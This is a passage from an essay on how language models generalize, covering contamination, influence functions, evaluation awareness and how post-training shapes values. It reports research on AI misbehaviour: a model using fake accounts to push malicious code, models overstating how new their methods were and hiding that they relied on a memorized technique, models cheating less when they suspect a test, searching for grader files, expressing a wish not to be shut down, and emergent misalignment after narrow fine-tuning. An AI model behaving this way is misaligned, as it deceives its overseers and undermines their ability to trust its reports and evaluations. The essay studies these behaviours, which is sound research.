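Kopiczko and colleagues compared repeated examples with an equal number of fresh ones. In that comparison, repetition always gives worse results than fresh data under Chai and Xiong's formula, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the conflict with the pretraining results.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Held-out loss rose with repetition in fine-tuning too, even as test scores improved, so by the standard used in the pretraining studies, the fine-tuned models were also overfitting. A model can get worse at predicting the exact words of other people's solutions while getting better at producing and finishing its own.

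The model also has different things to learn in the two stages. In pretraining, it has to learn the language and a vast number of facts, and each new document may contain something it couldn't learn by rereading old ones. A base model like Olmo 3 has already learned from about 6 trillion tokens, so a few hundred examples may be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. The pretraining formula doesn't extend to this case. The 400 examples contain at most 4 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained for 128 epochs, that gives a $z$ of over 200,000, and the formula would predict a useless model.

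In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism. They trained small networks on simple tasks, such as working out which 6 of 20 binary inputs determine an answer. A network trained on 16,384 examples learned this task in 1,500 steps. A network trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs took more than 2,000 steps, and each step required far more computation.

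Repeating a small sample reinforces its accidental imbalances. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes some layers of the network grow faster, which happens to speed up learning in the others. Even a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the content of the examples wasn't the main cause. Adjusting the layers' starting values or learning rates removed most of the advantage. The same effect might contribute to the fine-tuning result, but the experiments didn't include large pretrained models.

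The advantage may also depend on the small training budget. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on more than 2 million examples for two epochs, many times the 51,200 updates in this study. With that much training, even a model that rarely sees an example twice might learn to finish its answers.

### Small sets of examples about values

None of this research measured values. The scaling laws predict held-out loss, and the fine-tuning study used mathematics and science scores.

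Suppose a company has 400 carefully written examples of an assistant admitting mistakes and refusing to deceive people. It could repeat them many times in training or mix in thousands of less careful ones. The fine-tuning result still suggests that repetition is worth trying, especially if the base model has already learned what honesty is and mainly needs to learn that an assistant should be honest.

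Developers can also repeat a small set in pretraining without much harm to the model, for instance when they add documents about how an AI should behave. In sweeps by Chai and Xiong, when a tenth of the training tokens came from a repeated subset, a model could see that subset about 20 times before its held-out loss rose by 0.01 bits per byte. With the same share repeated 100 times, the 800-million-parameter model of Hernandez and colleagues performed only as well as one half its size.

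The success of training on wrong solutions is a reason for caution. If a model can learn to reason at length from examples that reach the wrong answer, it may be learning the form of the examples more than the judgement behind them. A model that had learned only the form of ethical reasoning might, when asked to help with a fraud, discuss everyone's interests and express concern about the victims, but still help.

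To find out which of the two a model learns from repetition, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model with the same number of updates but different numbers of distinct examples. They could then test the copies in kinds of situations that none of the examples covered.

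## What generalization means when training covers almost everything

The textbook test of whether a model has learned something general compares its loss on training data with its loss on held-out data. A student who has seen the same 100 exam questions fifty times may score much better on those than on 100 new ones, and the difference shows how much the student has memorized. The comparison works because the student saw the same questions often enough to learn them individually.

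Pretraining mostly doesn't work like that. When a model sees each passage about once, the training loss on a passage comes from a model that hasn't yet learned from it. Let $\theta_{t-1}$ be the model's parameters after $t-1$ adjustments and $x_t$ the next batch of text. If $x_t$ is a fresh random sample from the training source, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_{t-1}, x_t)\big] = L(\theta_{t-1}),$$

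where $\ell$ is the loss on the batch and $L$ is the average loss over all text from that source, which is also what held-out loss estimates. Duplicates aside, the equation holds for any model, whether it is learning grammar or storing phone numbers. The two losses nearly coincide in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence of generalization.

A researcher could instead measure the finished model's loss on text it has already seen. The average difference would still be tiny, because by the earlier capacity estimate, memorization could lower the average loss on that text by at most 0.7 percent for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. A model could memorize a few novels and every well-known test question and still show an average difference that small.

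### Absent from the data but not new

A held-out passage can be absent from the training data even when the data contains thousands of very similar passages. The table shows the expected number of training examples of a kind of situation, given how often it appears in text.

| How often the kind comes up | Person, 200 million tokens | Model, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million tokens | 20 | 1.5 million |
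| Once in a billion | 0.2 | 15,000 |
| Once in a trillion | 0.0002 | 15 |
| Once in 100 trillion | 0.000002 | 0.15 |

A person has about an 18 percent chance of having met a once-in-a-billion situation, so someone who writes a test from their own experience will tend to regard everything from the second row down as new. For the model, only the last row is likely to be new, and randomly held-out text will rarely contain such cases. Situations don't fall into neat kinds, as these figures require, but a finer division would only move the boundary between familiar and new.

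So "the model got an unseen question right" can describe very different achievements. Take the sum 36 × 47, which comes to 1,692.

In *recall*, the training data contains "36 × 47 = 1,692", perhaps in a table of products, and the model outputs the stored answer without needing any concept of multiplication.

In *recombination*, the model uses familiar steps in a new combination. It has never seen 36 × 47, but it has seen many worked examples of long multiplication, so it multiplies 36 by 40 and by 7, then adds 1,440 and 252.

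*Novelty.* Suppose someone had removed all mention of multiplication from a model's training data, and a prompt explains that 36 × 47 means adding 47 copies of 36. The model could do this, since it knows how to add. To handle larger numbers, it would have to discover for itself that it can split a number into parts, such as 47 into 40 and 7, and that this method works for any pair of numbers.

The sum and the correct answer are the same each time, so nobody can tell from the answer alone which of these happened. Whether a case is new also depends on the training data, so a problem that required a new idea from a mathematician in 1700 may require only recall from a current model. Recombination and novelty are also hard to separate, because any proof combines known symbols. The useful question is how large the familiar pieces are and how hard it was to see that they belonged together.

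### Changing a familiar task

Changing a task so that the stored answer becomes wrong can separate recall from recombination. For example, a model can be asked to multiply 36 by 47 in base 8. Those numerals stand for 30 (three eights and six) and 39, whose product is 1,170, written 2222 in base 8. If the model answers 1,692, the base-10 product of 36 and 47, it has probably recalled that product or applied the usual procedure without adapting it. If it answers 2222, it has carried out a calculation, unless it saw enough base-8 multiplication tables in training to recall the answer.

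In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran tests of this sort. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but did much worse in other bases. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. The rules of addition are equally simple in every base, so the difference probably reflects how often each base occurs in the training data.

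In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did the same with school mathematics. They turned word problems from a popular test into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores fell, and they fell much further when a problem included an irrelevant remark, for example that some of the kiwis in a basket were small. The larger drop is harder to interpret, because irrelevant remarks mislead people too.

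A different approach is to write new questions that match the old ones in difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time lost very little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old questions tended to lose more, which suggests they had partly memorized the test. These models are old now, but the pattern is useful because the strongest ones may have seen the old test too and could still solve new problems of the same type.

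Passing one of these altered tests shows that a model can go beyond stored answers, but not that it can do something new. Base 9 is unusual, for example, but textbooks explain it. The model may still be using procedures that thousands of documents describe.

### Paraphrased test questions

Contamination means that the training data includes test questions or their answers. Developers usually check for it by searching the training data for long word-for-word matches with the test, which misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, even though the usual filters did not flag its training data.

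Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that this happens in practice. They searched the training data of Olmo 3 for passages with the same meaning as test questions. They found such near-equivalents for 78 percent of a set of competitive programming problems, and exact copies of half the puzzles in a test of logical reasoning. Training on the near-equivalents raised scores on the matching questions and on other questions from the same test that the model had not seen in any form.

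This last result makes the word "contamination" a little misleading. A model that gets better at unseen questions has generalized, but possibly only to the habits of one group of test writers. The paper calls this shallow generalization. Removing all the paraphrases wouldn't fully solve the problem, since ordinary textbooks legitimately teach the same material and nobody would want to train a model without them.

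Contamination can also distort research on training methods. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues examined reports that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. They gave one of these models the first 60 percent of each question in a well-known test. It completed the rest exactly for over half the questions, but for none in a test released after the model. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no training set could have contained, only correct rewards helped. The random rewards had apparently brought out memorized material, so the reported gains were at least partly due to contamination of the test.

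### Tracing an answer to its documents

Altering the test leaves the training data unexamined. Influence functions estimate how much each training document shifted a particular output. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without the document, which would take far too much compute to do for millions of documents. An influence function instead estimates the result of that retraining from the finished model.

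Suppose training has found parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the data, and someone now gives one document $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters shift slightly. To find the shift, set the slope of the new total loss to zero and keep only the terms that are proportional to $\varepsilon$:

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

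Here $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest, and $H$ is a table recording how the slope of the loss along each parameter changes when any parameter moves. If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the answer under study, the shift changes it by about

$$\Delta f = -\varepsilon\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

A large positive value means extra weight on the document would make the answer more likely. For a model with 52 billion parameters, $H$ has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

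Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) first applied the method to models of that size, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In one example, a user raised the idea of shutting the AI down, and the AI answered that it didn't want that because it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages mostly shared a phrase with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise barely related to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages were related to the answer in meaning. Many dealt with survival or with AIs that have humanlike feelings, and the top one was a science fiction story.

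Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was imitating characters it had read about, and they found no evidence of planning behind the answer. The answer looks like recombination in the sense used above, since it puts a familiar character in a new conversation. An imitated wish can still matter if the model acts on it. The study also found a sharp limit to the larger models' abstraction, as a document's influence dropped to almost nothing when it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the test case.

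In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare factual recall with reasoning. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers that two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, gave to factual and mathematical questions. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions but almost never the answers to the mathematical ones, even when those answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million. Documents that influenced one calculation tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers, and many contained formulas or code that set out the method.

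That is good evidence that the models were recombining what they had learned rather than recalling answers. If the same pattern holds for 36 × 47, the influential documents would be explanations of long multiplication, whatever numbers they used. But the problems were simple, and every method the models needed was in the data, so the study provides little evidence about whether models can devise new methods.

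Later work has covered more data and raised doubts about the method. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens for the documents that influenced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. The documents that stated a fact were often not the ones that most influenced the model's answer, though the two overlapped more as models grew. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on fine-tuned models and found that it performed poorly in most settings. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between an answer and trillions of training tokens instead of estimating influence. Its results are easier to trust, but a match doesn't show that the matching text influenced the answer.

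### Open problems and research projects

A model can't recall the answer to a question that nobody has answered, so the mathematical results of late 2026 are the strongest evidence against the view that models only repeat their training data. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

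Other results support this. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Developers can train models on similar games, but a new game still has new rules to discover.

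The proofs rule out recall of the answer, but how much novelty they required is uncertain. A long proof may combine known techniques in an order no person had the patience to find. But Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. That is about as direct as evidence of novelty gets, although it rests on an expert's judgement of what counts as new.

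Results on research projects are much less impressive. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that no model met that standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. An earlier round found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with so small a token budget that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

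Owen and Bye (2026) designed another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, to separate invention from recall. They chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper describing it to invent something comparably good. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that paper's improvement after an adjustment for training time, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both made their methods sound newer than they were in their write-ups.

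During the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Its account of its work didn't mention the technique, but the transcript showed that it had searched the code for the technique's abbreviation, and Owen and Bye attributed its score mostly to memorization. Without the transcript, the score would have looked like a large gain in creativity.

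The study covers a single technique and doesn't isolate the ability to come up with ideas. Even models that knew the answer failed to match the original result, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out the experiments. This also makes the earlier models' low scores weaker evidence that those models can't invent.

The mathematical and research results conflict less than they seem to. With a proof checker, a model can detect exactly when a step fails, so it can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones. Feedback in a research project is slower and noisier, and there is no check on whether a question was worth asking. People also hear about the famous problems that AI has solved but rarely about those it tried and failed to solve, whereas Epoch reported every task. The evidence is consistent with models being able to produce novel ideas when there is a reliable way to separate good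 ideas from bad, and falling back on familiar ones when they have to judge for themselves. Moral judgement has no proof checker, so on this point it resembles the research projects more than the proofs.

### Do people generalize better?

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this obvious and fundamental. One of his examples is a model that fixes a bug but introduces another. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologizes and brings back the first. Yet such a model can score very well on programming tests. Sutskever suspects that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind, and that models which generalize poorly then learn to do well on the tests without learning the wider skill.

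Evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for millions of years. Sutskever doubts that it explains their skill at language, mathematics and programming, which are recent, and takes that skill as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the claim if it means that models can't do well far from their training data. The claim may still be true in the sense that people need far fewer examples to reach the same breadth, or that their competence has fewer strange gaps. Epoch's results are some evidence of such gaps, since a researcher able to prove a famous conjecture would normally notice that a fifth of an experiment had failed because of a setting.

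Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* offers an explanation of how people might generalize from so little data. By a very loose estimate, the brain has about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it learns from a small, varied stream of experience. Gwern proposes that it learns in very large steps. In a neural network, a step that is too large can throw the parameters out of the solution they were settling into, hence "catapulting". Solutions that depend on the exact details of particular examples are easily lost this way, while those that work over a broad range of parameter values tend to survive. The learner would perform poorly for a long time and forget most of what it saw, but would eventually generalize robustly.

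This would explain why people forget their early childhood, why young children can recover from the loss of large parts of the brain, and why few adults can recite a page after one reading. Language models would instead be doing something closer to averaging over an enormous number of cases, which makes them knowledgeable but strangely brittle. Gwern expects a model trained like a brain to withstand adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered to cause an error) and to be safe "for the *right* reasons".

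Gwern's own rating of the idea is "unlikely". One difficulty is that ordinary networks seem to learn from small datasets about as well as brains do in narrow, like-for-like tests. There is also little direct evidence. Kim and colleagues found that very strong weight decay lets larger models keep improving on a fixed dataset, which is broadly in line with the proposal, but the gain was about twofold. Gwern suggests testing the idea directly by training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, cycling the step size up and down, and then trying it on arithmetic and on images designed to fool it. If the test succeeded, forgetting would be part of why people's behaviour carries over to new situations, and a model that remembered less might be easier to trust.

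### Tests that models have read about

Training data includes plenty of text about alignment tests. Developers publish long reports on how they test their models, researchers publish the scenarios, and journalists write about the most alarming ones. A new scenario in which an AI finds evidence of fraud in a company's email may share no sentence with the training data and still belong to a genre the model has been trained on extensively. The model can also easily learn the right answer for that genre.

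The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

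A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and a model that always wondered about tests would also do so in real use. Another measure is how often a model correctly identifies a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor recognized fewer tests but mentioned them more often, in 11 percent of interactions. Counting what models write may therefore miss most of their awareness of tests.

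Results differ on whether knowing that it is being evaluated changes a model's behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI researchers studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas most people fear that models will do better when tested.

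*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports results from a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also fit with OpenAI's finding, because the line both mentions a test and hints that the test measures behaviour.

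Anthropic has looked for such effects inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scored the result (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of which way the choices went or how much they changed, which is cheema's main complaint.

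A dispute over a 2026 incident shows why this matters in practice. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models' training had improved or the models could tell they were being tested.

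Some of this awareness must come from training on text about tests, since a model needs the concept of an alignment evaluation before it can suspect one. But there is reason to think that later reinforcement learning makes such suspicion a habit. Every task in reinforcement learning has a grader, and a model that works out what the grader rewards will often score higher. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Hobbhahn (2025) described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py". Awareness had risen from 1 or 2 percent of cases in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Those are different models, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole rise. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggests that text about tests isn't the whole explanation,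 because both models had presumably been trained on a great deal of it, although the newer one may have been trained on more.

Some of the awareness may need neither, because many test scenarios look staged. With an incriminating email placed at the top of the inbox, a perceptive person would become suspicious without having heard of alignment research. Researchers could separate these causes by pretraining two versions of a model, one of them without any documents about AI testing, and then applying reinforcement learning to half the copies of each version. If the version pretrained without those documents still learned to recognize tests, filtering the training data would do little good. Testers would then have to make their scenarios much more realistic, or compare them with decisions from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

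## The case that a small part of the data sets a model's values

Post-training uses a tiny share of a model's tokens, yet it is where developers do most of their work on teaching an assistant to be honest, careful and kind. It is natural to conclude that a model's values come mainly from there. Whether that's right depends partly on what "come from" means. Someone who says that a value comes from a particular dataset could mean that

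- adding the dataset is enough to produce the value,
- the model would have a different value without the dataset, or
- the dataset accounts for most of the total influence on the value.

These meanings can point to different data. Suppose a model admits its mistakes whenever a score reaches 10. General web text adds 8 points, and each of three small sets of conversations adds 3.

| Training data | Score | Admits mistakes? |
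|---|---|---|
| Web text and all three sets | 17 | Yes |
| Web text and any two sets | 14 | Yes |
| Web text and any one set | 11 | Yes |
| Web text alone | 8 | No |
| All three sets, no web text | 9 | No |

Once the model has learned from the web text, any one of the three sets of conversations is enough to produce the behaviour. Leaving out one set changes nothing, because the other two make up for it. The web text is the only one of the four sources whose removal changes the behaviour, yet more than half of the score, 9 points out of 17, comes from the three sets together. One researcher could trace the model's honesty to the first set of conversations, another to the web text, and a third to the conversations as a whole, and each would be right in a different sense.

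In real training, the effect of a dataset depends on what came before it, and the datasets' shares of influence may not add up neatly. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty tried to measure something like these shares. They applied influence functions to a model's social and moral judgements so that they could add up the estimated influence across the training data. Most other experiments on values train a finished base model further on a small dataset and look for a change. They show that the dataset was enough to change that model, but provide little evidence about its share of the total influence.

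The argument for the small part of the data goes like this:

1. A small dataset can change how a model behaves across many situations.
2. Whatever changes behaviour across many situations sets the model's values.
3. So a small part of the data can set a model's values.

### A thousand examples

The best-known early evidence for the first premise is a model called LIMA. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) made it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 600 of the pairs from Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote another 200 themselves. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, the length of seven or eight novels. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

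In a test with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve the quality of the answers, but more varied prompts and better responses did. Adding just 30 longer dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45 to 76 percent.

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Later work supports parts of this. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that base models can perform strongly as assistants with prompting alone. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that alignment training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response.

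The hypothesis fits the first premise but fits the conclusion poorly. If 1,000 examples are enough because pretraining has already taught the model nearly everything it needs, then those examples are unlikely to be the source of its values.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Showing that the 13 examples caused this would require a comparison with a model trained on only the other 987. LIMA was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was only implicit. It told one user that it was unethical to try to break up a happy couple, but it recommended a drug to another who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog.

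### Does a small dataset teach more than style?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that LIMA's tests mostly rewarded style. They fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that require several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

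$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a fitted constant. Each doubling of the examples therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor. When they sorted the mistakes by type, formatting errors had stopped falling after about 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the data grew.

They also trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of a set of school problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's own grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24 percent. This is a good reason not to treat a grader's preference as evidence of anything deeper than a pleasant manner.

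*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replies that the hypothesis needs a target level of performance before anyone can test it. It defines the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, for someone who already has a model with parameters $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ using } \theta \ge \delta\}.$$

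This is the length of the shortest program that gets the model to the target, counting any prompts, examples or parameter changes it contains. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2 percent on the same type of school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach its best performance. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. Pretraining had made good performance possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to get it, though Olmo's post-training also included practice material for these tests.

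As far as I know, nobody has measured the complexity of honesty or kindness this way. Moral behaviour probably has parts of both kinds. Declining an openly malicious request may be mostly a matter of format, which a few examples can teach. Noticing that the neighbour with the barking dog is planning to drug someone else's pet takes some reasoning about the situation, and a model might keep getting better at that with more data.

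### Which stage changes a model's values?

LIMA measured helpfulness more than values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked values more directly by asking partly trained models 550 contested questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified each one as supportive, neutral or opposed. They first fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers.

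Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the WildChat dataset raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came within the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. People mostly use both datasets to make a model follow instructions, so these stances were a side effect. WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

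Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the answers much less, and Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. That seems slightly too strong, because with one algorithm supportive answers about climate change rose by 27 points, not far below the largest change they highlight from fine-tuning. They suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually express the same values, so they built a new set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. On this set, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, raised supportive answers about immigration by 53 points when those were the preferred answers. An older algorithm that penalizes the model for moving far from its fine-tuned version still changed almost nothing.

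*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reaches a different conclusion about preference training in its study of Olmo 3. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter model after each training stage on 43,960 requests, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values. A judging model scored the responses, and the researchers ranked the values much as a chess federation ranks players from game results.

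The ranking changed most during fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations and during DPO. It changed least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the tasks had checkable answers and didn't touch on values. The size of a dataset didn't predict its effect. An earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples had changed values less than DPO did, although *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million reasoning examples and about 260,000 DPO pairs.

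Some of these changes were probably unintended. Fine-tuning moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again. In one example, the model learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis. Sun, Conmy and Engels could partly predict the changes without doing the training, as they report in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They compared the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers and checked which values the difference pointed toward. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, but most of the change was the model refusing less often.

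The two studies are consistent if preference training changes a model's values whenever the paired answers differ in values. The answers in Olmo's pairs apparently differed in how readily they complied with requests. Even when paired answers differ, knowing which one is preferred may not show how the model's values will change. In a separate experiment, the Olmo researchers used pairs in which the preferred answer was the safer one, and the model still became less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what the model would have written on its own.

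The small part of the data that sets a model's values can be spread across many examples rather than concentrated in a few decisive ones. The Olmo researchers could make similar predictions from just 1 percent of a dataset, which suggests that the values were spread thinly throughout it.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained models on mixtures in which 0 to 100 percent of the answers came from one group. A majority in the data became a larger majority in the models' answers. On survey questions whose content the training had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. They had therefore learned a general leaning as well as answers specific to the training questions.

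Models with the same final leaning also differed in how easily a prompt could reverse it, which a survey of a finished model would not show. The researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched answers on 14 percent of the relevant questions, compared with 39 percent for models that had started out neutral.

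### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on data that doesn't appear to concern values provides striking support for the first premise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. Similar training had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

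The effect also occurs with data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports the same kind of spread after reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training, where the effect can't simply come from losing safety habits.

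Very small datasets can also change a model's behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately trained faults into models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in order to experiment on them. Only about 20 examples, repeated ten times, produced sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. About 1,000 produced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The training targeted these faults, whereas nothing in the insecure code mentioned enslaving anyone.

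### Selecting a disposition or building one

I think the first premise is well supported. The second is much less secure, because "sets" is ambiguous. Someone who sets a radio to a station determines what comes out of it, but had no part in making the programme. A small dataset might likewise select a disposition that pretraining had already built. If it only selects, several things should follow:

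- The base model should already represent the disposition internally, and the fine-tuned model should use that representation.
- Datasets on unrelated subjects should produce the same disposition, as long as they suggest the same sort of character.
- The new behaviour should include details that appear nowhere in the small dataset.
- The same dataset should have different effects on models with different pretraining.

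If a dataset builds a disposition, the model's behaviour should stay close to the examples and broaden only as they become more varied.

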